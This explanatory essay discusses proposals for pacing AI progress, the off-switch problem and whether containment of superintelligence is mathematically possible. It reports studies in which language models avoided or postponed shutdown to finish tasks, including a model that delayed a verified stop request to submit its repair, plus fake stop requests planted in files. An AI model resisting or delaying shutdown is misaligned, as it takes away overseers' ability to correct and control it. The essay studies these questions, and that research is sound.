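
The evidence so far is mostly against a self-sustaining loop of this kind. OpenAI's progress accelerated steeply in 2026, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he credits automation with a smaller part, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. When Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on two unpublished research questions in July 2026, the agents did all the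 engineering, but the scientists who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says AI cannot yet build its own successor without people, though it may be able to soon.

Pachocki also gives a reason to doubt that the loop will stay weak. For more than a year, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics. After one upgrade, the models began to answer one question after another that its staff had long thought about. He thinks research on training methods could see a similar run of results as soon as 2027, because researchers in that field have often missed simple ideas for years. He acknowledges that the field depends more on experiments than mathematics does. An AI cannot shorten the computer time that experiments need merely by thinking faster, although it may choose better experiments.

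### Waiting periods

Amodei called for slower progress in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His specific proposals followed on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier as a whole. He uses "full recursive self-improvement" to mean a model building its successor with no human involvement.

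Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period during which a developer may not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. He compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days and exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it.

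Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Unlike a waiting period that applies every time a model advances the frontier, this delay holds back only one model.

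Suppose a company takes four months to develop a model that can help with research, and each later model takes half as long as the one before. The development times are 4, 2, 1 and ½ months, and so on, and their total never exceeds eight months, however many models there are. Now suppose that all research stops for a fixed period after each model.

| Wait after each model | Months for 1 cycle | 5 cycles | 10 cycles | 20 cycles |
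|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 14 days | 4.5 | 10.0 | 12.6 | 17.2 |
| 60 days | 6.0 | 17.6 | 27.7 | 47.4 |
| 90 days | 7.0 | 22.5 | 37.6 | 67.1 |

Ten cycles take about 38 months with a 90-day wait after each model, and between 12 and 13 months with a 14-day wait. More importantly, a 90-day wait limits a company to at most about four cycles a year, however clever its models become, and a 14-day wait limits it to 26. Neither wait limits how much more capable each model is than the last.

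The halving is an extreme assumption. Without a wait, the tenth cycle would last less than six hours, far too short to train a frontier model. The calculation also assumes that the company obeys the rule and nothing useful happens while it waits.

That last assumption is the weakest, because the rule restricts only the new model, while people and older models can keep working. Suppose that each new model doubles the speed of research, and that the company spends each 90-day wait using the best model it is already allowed to use. Ten cycles then take about 17 months instead of 38. The ceiling also disappears, because by the tenth model even the permitted models are so fast that the research takes only about a week.

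A more detailed model gives a similar result. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put Amodei's proposal into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how quickly AI could advance. In the model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37, because research continued with a model only slightly behind the newest. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not gain the extra year or two that Amodei's September essay had argued could greatly reduce the risk. The reason for the short delay does not depend on the forecasting model, but the figures do, and nobody can check that model against a real case.

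A stricter rule could also stop training of the next model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) rejects this because developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and ideas for better training would pile up during the wait and then take effect all at once. Another version, from the AI Futures Project, would allow only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier to help with research. In the example above, that would lengthen the delay, but the older systems would still improve.

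A short wait is better justified as time for inspection. If people find during those 14 or 90 days that a new model exceeds a limit its predecessor stayed within, they can correct it before it influences the design of the next one. But the wait may be too short. annawang notes that more capable models may have faults that appear only over long tasks or when many copies work together, and suggests starting with about ten days and possibly increasing the period to 90.

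### Limits based on perplexity

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement published on the same day as Amodei's proposal, OpenAI proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". It argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

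The statement's second principle would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This depends on a measure of capability that different companies can share. Pachocki proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity averages how surprising the actual tokens were:

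log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

*N* is the number of tokens, and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 to three successive tokens, its log-perplexity is about 0.92. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.5, which is the same average uncertainty as a choice among two and a half equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

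OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code. The second and third columns below follow from its figures if it uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
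| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

These changes in perplexity look small compared with the changes in what the models could do. The next range that concerns Pachocki is no further from the 0.76 model than GPT-4 was from GPT-3.5. He does not know what abilities will appear there and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. The main attraction of a cap on perplexity is that it could hold back abilities that nobody tests for, provided that they depend on better prediction, whereas a rule against models that can design a dangerous virus covers only that ability.

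Using perplexity as the measure would also close a gap in Aguirre's cap on computing power, because perplexity reflects gains in training efficiency that such a cap misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who makes this comparison but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for controlling the pace.

Perplexity misses improvements that come after pretraining, as Pachocki says. Suppose a test document contains the line "17 × 24 = 408". A model that has to predict the answer immediately might give it a probability of 10 per cent. If it is allowed to write out 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 first, that probability might rise to 99 per cent. Perplexity is based on the 10 per cent figure, because the document does not contain the working. A developer could therefore train a model to reason for longer and make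 it much more useful without changing its perplexity.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. It compares 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models of equal perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The first rate is 52 per cent of the second, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent, so a cap on perplexity might at most halve the speed of progress.

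Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If a cap were imposed, companies would also move money and researchers into the kinds of improvement it still allowed, which might then come faster than in his data. Halving the speed of improvement would still help, but it would not set a maximum level of capability, which OpenAI's first principle requires.

A company could also manipulate the score to make its model seem less capable than it is. In Ivanov's example, a model never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An inspector would notice such a crude trick, but there may be subtler versions. Even honest comparisons are hard, because companies use different training data and test on different texts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI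 Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made this objection, and that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score does not prove accuracy.

Text is partly unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller reductions in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. A measurement error that made no difference for GPT-4 might therefore hide a dangerous improvement in a later model.

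Pachocki wants companies to agree on a limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, but he has not set a first limit or a date. His example of such an achievement is a replacement for the tools that now look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, since OpenAI has found models harder to monitor as they become more capable. That condition may prove more useful than the numerical limit, because if people cannot tell what a model is doing, they have a reason to stop there whatever its perplexity.

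### Who would check, and who would be bound?

A waiting period is easier to check than most limits on AI research because it involves a date and a particular model. annawang suggests that developers file a hash of each version with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights, and changing any weight changes it. If a company later says the model it is using has completed its wait, the auditor can compare that model's fingerprint with the one on file.

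This catches a company that files one model and uses another, but not one that uses a model it never filed, and research inside a company leaves few traces that outsiders can see. The exemption for safety work makes checking harder, since a new model that finds faults in training code helps with both safety and capability. Evaluators working inside the company might notice a breach, if they can see enough. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports using such evaluators but thinks that companies have not given them the full access they were promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He also doubts that any specification for a risk report could stop a determined company from gaming it.

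The 14-day rule applies only to Anthropic. Google released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei estimates leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A law could cover all the American companies, but if research really stopped for 90 days after each model, the lead over China would be gone after two to four models.

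The lead would last longer under Gould and Bostock's estimate that a 60-day wait would cause a total delay of about four months. A rule that older models can work around does little to delay superintelligence, so a country that adopts it loses little ground to its rivals. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement, resuming slowly only if the negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

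Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to the regulator. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep competitors out. Amodei had addressed part of this in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He would let the government block a model only for unacceptable risks in four areas, one of them automated AI research, and asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These limits would restrict how an agency could use its power but would not give it knowledge of its own. An official deciding whether to extend a 90-day wait would depend heavily on evidence from the company that wants the wait to end.

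Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under a ban, officials would not have to decide when each new model is ready, but they would still have to decide which models are too powerful. They would need a reliable measure of capability to do that, and both the bill and OpenAI's proposal lack one.

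## Would a capable system leave its limits and its off switch alone?

A limit has to be stronger if the system tries to get around it. If a superintelligence had no reason to leave its sandbox, the sandbox would only have to contain accidents. Otherwise, the system would look for gaps and work against the people who approve its requests.

The off switch matters most, because people need it when another limit fails. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) quotes Stuart Russell, who calls the off-switch problem "the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems". He reasons that people who can switch a machine off may also be able to control it in other ways.

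### Why most goals favour staying on

A machine can be indifferent to its own existence and still avoid a shutdown that would stop it from finishing its task, as Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. So an AI can have a reason to resist a shutdown even if nobody programs it to preserve itself, contrary to a view mentioned in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

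In 2012 Bostrom generalised this into "instrumental convergence", the idea that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Staying on is one such aim, and gaining resources, which Dewey's essay warned about, is another.

This shows that many agents would have a reason to stay on, but not that they would act on it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that an agent may have several goals. An assistant that wants to fetch coffee and also wants to do what its owner says has a reason to stay on and a reason to stop when she tells it to. Bostrom's thesis doesn't settle which reason is stronger. Thorstad adds that human extinction would frustrate many goals, such as pleasing customers.

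In 2021 Alexander Turner and four co-authors proved a theorem that formalises part of the argument. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) summarises it as showing that, under certain symmetries in the environment, optimal policies tend to acquire and maintain power. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal one earns as much reward as possible. Power here roughly means the ability to achieve many different goals.

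In a small example, an agent can switch itself off, or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. Someone assigns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes at random. There are 24 ways to do this, and switching off gets the highest reward in only six of them. In the other 18, the best plan begins with staying on. With 99 rooms, staying on would be best for 99 per cent of the possible assignments. Staying on is usually best because most of the outcomes that could have the highest reward require it, even though it earns no reward in itself.

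This example is symmetric because the outcomes are interchangeable, so swapping the rewards for "off" and for a room produces another possible goal. The result also requires an agent that plans optimally and gives enough weight to later rewards. Most importantly, "most goals" counts every assignment of rewards equally, whereas developers do not choose goals at random. The theorem is good evidence that a goal chosen without any thought for shutdown will usually favour staying on, but much weaker evidence about a system whose developers have tried to make it stop when told.

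### A machine that is unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try to give a machine its own reason to keep its off switch working. In their off-switch game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Neth explains the game with an example from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40 per cent chance that she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, on average.

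Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human always makes the right choice for herself, the robot never loses by letting her decide, and it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. They compare the result to a theorem about the value of free information, which Neth credits to I. J. Good.

The result depends on the assumption that the human's answer is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, and say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler travelling alone. Neth asks how reliable the answer has to be. Alice might misspeak, deceive herself or lie for strategic reasons. If her answer is wrong with probability *ε*, then:

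gain from asking = (1 − *ε*)*L* − *εG*

*L* is the average loss that a correct refusal prevents, and *G* is the average benefit that a mistaken refusal loses. In the hotel example, *L* is 0.4 × 20, or 8, and *G* is 18. The second row below is Neth's own case of a more confident Rob, and the third makes Rob more confident still.

| What Rob thinks the booking is worth | Value of booking without asking | Value of asking if Alice is never wrong | Error rate above which Rob should not ask |
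|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

An assistant has good reason to ask even an unreliable user when it is unsure, but almost none when it is confident, and people are wrong about what they want far more often than once in 10,000 times. A superintelligence would presumably be confident about many things, so it would have the weakest incentive to ask, even though it is the system in which people would most need that incentive.

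Neth accepts that if Rob's confidence is justified, Alice is better off when Rob doesn't ask, but questions where that confidence comes from. The game was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. If Rob's obedience depends on its initial beliefs about what people want, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Russell imagines a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A machine that was wrongly certain people wouldn't mind would go ahead without asking.

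Designers could make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and more so when it has more actions to choose from. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* extends the model to robots that know things people do not, and finds that even a robot helping perfectly rational people would sometimes avoid shutdown.

Neth also doubts that every machine would value what it could learn by asking. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. Even a machine that simply maximises expected value might refuse free information if it thought it could update its beliefs incorrectly, and any real machine could make that mistake.

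### Removing the preference for a longer run

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) is about designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some harmless-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

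Suppose an agent expects to score 10 points if it stays on and 4 if it shuts down (the numbers are invented). If it leaves the button alone, someone will press it with a 50 per cent chance, so the agent expects 7 points. By interfering, it could lower that chance to 10 per cent and expect 9.4 points, or raise it to 90 per cent and expect 4.6. It therefore lowers the chance. If it expected only 2 points from staying on, it would raise the chance instead.

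Thorstad objects that nobody in this example has asked the agent to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm, so an agent that cares what people want may see less value in staying on after hearing it. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning, which fails in both cases when the agent is confident that the people are mistaken.

An agent that was exactly indifferent between staying on and shutting down would leave the button alone, but a small change in the rewards can end that indifference. Suppose the agent is indifferent between collecting three coins and shutting down after one hour, and collecting five coins and shutting down after two. It prefers six coins to five, so to be consistent it must prefer six coins in two hours to three in one. If a sixth coin becomes available, the agent therefore has a reason to delay its shutdown.

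Thornley proposes building agents that have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. Such an agent prefers six coins in two hours to five coins in two hours. It has no preference between either of these and three coins in one hour, and adding a thousand coins to either two-hour option would not create one. This is meant to leave the agent with no reason to influence when it shuts down.

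Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested a training method for this in 2026. As Thorstad describes it, the agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button to make the game last longer. The researchers' reward function discouraged an agent from choosing the same length every time. They then measured its neutrality:

neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log<sub>2</sub> Pr(*l*)

Pr(*l*) is the probability that the agent's game has length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer game 90 per cent of the time scores about 0.47. A second measure, usefulness, is the share of the available coins that an agent collected given the length of its game. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

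The test shows that training can remove an agent's preference about how long its game lasts, in a very simple world. But a perfectly neutral agent still lengthens its game half the time, so the test doesn't show that it would leave a real off switch alone. That conclusion depends on the further claim that an agent with no preference about length won't make any effort to change it.

Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents achieve less. If the short game offers one coin and the long game 1,000, an ordinary agent collects 1,000, while a neutral one averages about 500. Both still count as perfectly useful, because the measure compares each game only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't what people normally mean by useful. Thorstad calls the loss a high "safety tax" and says that whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely systems are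 to resist shutdown in the first place.

### What models do when told to stop

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request for a problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and kept answering 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

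Instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction brought its rate down to 2 per cent.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were simply following conflicting instructions to solve the problems and to shut down. Thorstad reports that when they made the shutdown instruction clearer and explained how to comply, three leading models stopped resisting. The models complied even when the researchers told them that a more capable system would replace them.

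This is strong evidence against a general will to survive, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on one. A model that avoids a shutdown to finish its maths problems behaves as he predicted. A clear instruction was enough to outweigh the task, which is reassuring. The agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently didn't need a wish to survive either.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in more ordinary work. They inserted a request to stop into records of agents doing programming jobs and observed how each of seven models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their trusted operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers.

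The table shows the second set of tasks, which had the highest rate, and two other tests in which the models could not check signatures. The models received genuine requests in one of these tests, while in the other the researchers hid a fake request in a file or search result, so stopping would be a mistake.

| Model | Failed to stop, could check signature | Failed to stop, could not check | Stopped for a fake request |
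|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some of what looks like resistance is therefore reasonable suspicion about who is pressing the off switch. An agent that lets anyone stop it is easy to sabotage, but it would be dangerous if no one could, so a reliable off switch needs a reliable way to prove who is pressing it.

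Suspicion doesn't explain all the failures, though. In the developer sessions, about 61 per cent of them came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. Kimi confirmed one shutdown request but still postponed the shutdown because its finished repair was "unsubmitted". It was told on another occasion to stop because its budget was nearly gone, and it decided to hurry and apply the repair first.

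GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, two of the strongest models tested, were among the most obedient when they could check the signature. In Palisade's test, the most capable models had resisted most. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but together they give little support to the idea that resistance simply rises with capability.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions a separate 2026 experiment on self-preservation, in which models acted to preserve another model. It also warns that a model's choice to keep running in a test doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive.

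Biyani and colleagues tested only what a model does after a request arrives. An agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would count as fully compliant. They also gave the models ordinary tasks, so their results can't show how a model would behave if it had acquired a harmful goal of its own in training. On the two sets of programming tasks, AI judges nearly always recognised the transcripts as tests, so the models may also have recognised that they were being tested. The developer sessions were harder to tell from real use.

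### Do trained systems need such drives?

Turner's theorem is about optimal agents, but today's systems learn by training. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extend the argument to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). In training, an agent learns which behaviour earns rewards in the situations it meets, but many different goals would fit that experience equally well. On Thorstad's account, they assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of these goals. Suppose the agent then meets a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Any goal that favours shutting down can be turned into one that favours carrying on by swapping the two rewards. If there are many ways to carry on, there are many such swaps, so more of the possible goals favour carrying on, and the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

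Thorstad thinks the assumption of equal likelihood is wrong. Someone who has learned not to steal doesn't need separate training to know she shouldn't take an unattended albino snake. Trained AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as what counts as theft, and apply them to new cases. A model that has learned to respect people's requests can therefore work out that it should respect a request to shut down, especially an urgent one with good reasons behind it.

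He also argues that people set the bar too high when they ask for a system that always does what they want. To avoid catastrophe, they need only one that isn't so indifferent to their wishes that it would destroy them even after they emphatically warned it not to. He gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but won't eat him.

He is right about equal likelihood. Language models do carry lessons over to new situations, and his view would predict the low failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. The dog example is less reassuring, because people have bred dogs for thousands of years and could restrain any that turned on them.

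A system can also learn a slightly different lesson from the one its developers intended, as the coin-collecting agent did. Kimi seems to have learned something like "stop when the operator tells you to, unless you have nearly finished". In a programming job, this delays the stop by a few minutes. Developers can correct such exceptions, but only those they notice in training, testing or use. The most important case is one where people ask a superintelligence to stop when it is close to finishing something disastrous, and nobody can rehearse that safely. Developers would have to trust that what the system learned from small interruptions still applies.

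## Does mathematics show that control is impossible?

Developers would not have to rely on trust if they could calculate beforehand whether a system would do harm. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) prove that no program can do this in every case and conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, even in principle. The proof is correct, but the conclusion depends on a very demanding definition of containment.

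### A general test for harm

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever finish. Many cases are easy, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that the problem is undecidable, meaning no single program can give the correct answer in every case.

Suppose somebody claims to have such a program, called Halt. A programmer can then write a second program, Contrary, which reads the code of any program and uses Halt to predict whether that program would finish if it received its own code as input. If Halt outputs yes, Contrary runs forever, and if Halt outputs no, Contrary stops. If Contrary receives its own code, it finishes exactly when Halt predicts that it won't, so Halt gets at least one case wrong.

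Alfonseca and colleagues next suppose that somebody has written a function Harm(*R*, *D*), which reports whether running program *R* on input *D* would harm people. For any program *T* and input *I*, they construct a new program, HaltHarm, with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*, cut off from the outside world.
2. Harm people.

The first step is isolated, so it can't hurt anyone, and the program reaches the second step only if the first one finishes. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if *T* halts on *I*. Anyone with a working Harm function could apply it to HaltHarm and solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no such function exists.

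Nobody can yet predict what some short, ordinary programs will do. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, no such number exists. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but they cannot yet say whether the program would ever open the safe.

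The proof would work just as well if the second step were sending an email. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in 1953. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. An algorithm can easily decide whether a program is less than 100 lines long, because that depends only on the text. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived, because whether a program displays superintelligence also depends on what it does.

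### From "no general test" to "no containment"

In this argument, a machine counts as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and allows it to act otherwise. The argument also relies on the assumption that a superintelligence can run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. A strategy for containing it would then have to evaluate Harm for every program, which nobody can do.

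Under this definition, a sealed box doesn't count as containment, because it blocks harmless actions as well as harmful ones. The theorem therefore rules out a controller that stops every harmful action and allows every harmless one. People worried about extinction care far more about stopping the harmful actions than about allowing the harmless ones. In the abstract of the later journal version, Alfonseca and colleagues write that "total containment" is impossible, which is a more accurate claim.

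*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, replies to this assumption by pointing out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, anyone can predict what a program that prints one sentence and stops will do, even though no procedure can predict every program.

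Alfonseca and colleagues foresaw this, so they assume that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as part of its work. CSER answers that engineers could build it not to. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but people do only the calculations they have a reason to do. A superintelligence would presumably run programs that were likely to finish and to help with its task.

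CSER is right that the theorem doesn't settle the matter, but CSER's proposal has become harder to follow since 2021 because coding agents now routinely write and run their own programs. Alfonseca and colleagues also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. They write that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, and that problems like epidemics and climate change don't allow such restrictions. CSER concedes much of this, accepting that complex programs can have consequences nobody foresees and calling this a great potential source of risk.

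### What a cautious checker gives up

Pérez-Acle considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides which ones may run. If a program ever opens the safe, a gatekeeper who watches it for long enough will see it. But watching can't establish that a program will never open the safe, because it might do so at the next step.

The gatekeeper can still admit only the programs it can prove safe and refuse all the others. Such a checker is easy to write. The crudest version refuses any program that contains the instruction to open the safe. It would refuse HaltHarm immediately, without determining whether the first step ever finishes, because the code contains the harmful step.

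But the checker also refuses some safe programs, as does every checker that never admits a harmful one. A program could search for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept, and open the safe if it found one. If the checker would accept such a proof, the program would find it and do harm by opening the safe. A checker that never admits a harmful program therefore accepts no such proof, so the search goes on forever and the safe stays shut. The program is harmless, but the checker can't admit it. Pérez-Acle built a program of this kind for each of four checkers, and each program was only about 940 characters longer than its checker.

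Refusing that program loses nothing useful, but the checker may refuse many useful programs along with it. When Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple programming language, methods that demand conclusive evidence certified 98.2 per cent of them as safe. In an exhaustive test of very small machines, the crude ban on the forbidden instruction admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe ones with three internal states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. These figures are little guide to the programs that real agents write, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges. However, operating systems already use this approach. The eBPF verifier admits an extension to the system's core only if it can prove the extension safe.

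Pérez-Acle found that random programs rarely cause a gatekeeper trouble, but programs written to defeat it always do. A superintelligence could easily write such programs. A gatekeeper that requires proof of safety would reject them. The superintelligence would do much better against a gatekeeper that guesses, such as a trained model that rates code as safe or unsafe, because a fast checker of this kind must give a wrong answer, or no answer, for some programs.

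Some rules are harder to check than a ban. Suppose every customer must eventually get an answer. Watching a program can't confirm that it obeys this rule, because the next customer may wait forever. It can't prove a violation either, because a missing answer may still come. The inaction clause of Asimov's first law imposes this kind of duty. For a checkable rule, Pérez-Acle advises requiring the system to do something visible, such as publish a signed approval before it acts. Once the approval has been published, nothing the system does later can change the fact that it was.

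A time limit removes the undecidability. If every program has to stop within a million steps, the gatekeeper can run each one in a sandbox until it stops and see what it does. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. A gatekeeper who wants to judge a superintelligence's plans by reading them rather than running them in full must therefore accept some refusals or some mistakes. Sandbox tests can also be wrong, because a simulated hospital may not respond to a plan as a real one would.

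*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues from Rice's theorem that developers should start with parts they have proved safe and join them in ways they have proved preserve safety, rather than build an arbitrary system and then try to find out whether it is safe. This method can produce infinitely many different systems, all of them safe by construction.

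An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each answer, so it always finishes, and its developers could in principle test every possible input. But even a 100-bit input has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take some 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that takes less computation, in which a separate "judge" function checks each answer and replaces any that it rejects with a safe default. Every final output then meets the judge's criteria, whatever the network computed.

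The guarantee can fail when developers run the network in a loop, as they do to make an agent. The agent may never finish, and a judge that examines one answer at a time may miss a harm that builds up over many answers. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They say this makes the safety question decidable but does not make the system safe, and that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

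### Finite machines and machines that change

Real computers have finite memory, so they can't run the unlimited computations that these proofs rely on. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that an exhaustive search could decide whether any one finite system is safe, but argues that this doesn't help much.

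The size of the search is a serious practical obstacle to verifying a system by brute force. Chess is finite and therefore solvable in principle, but it has about 10<sup>44</sup> positions, far too many for any computer to check. A machine with 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. Gumbau Mezquita shows that for some safety requirements no efficient shortcut exists, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

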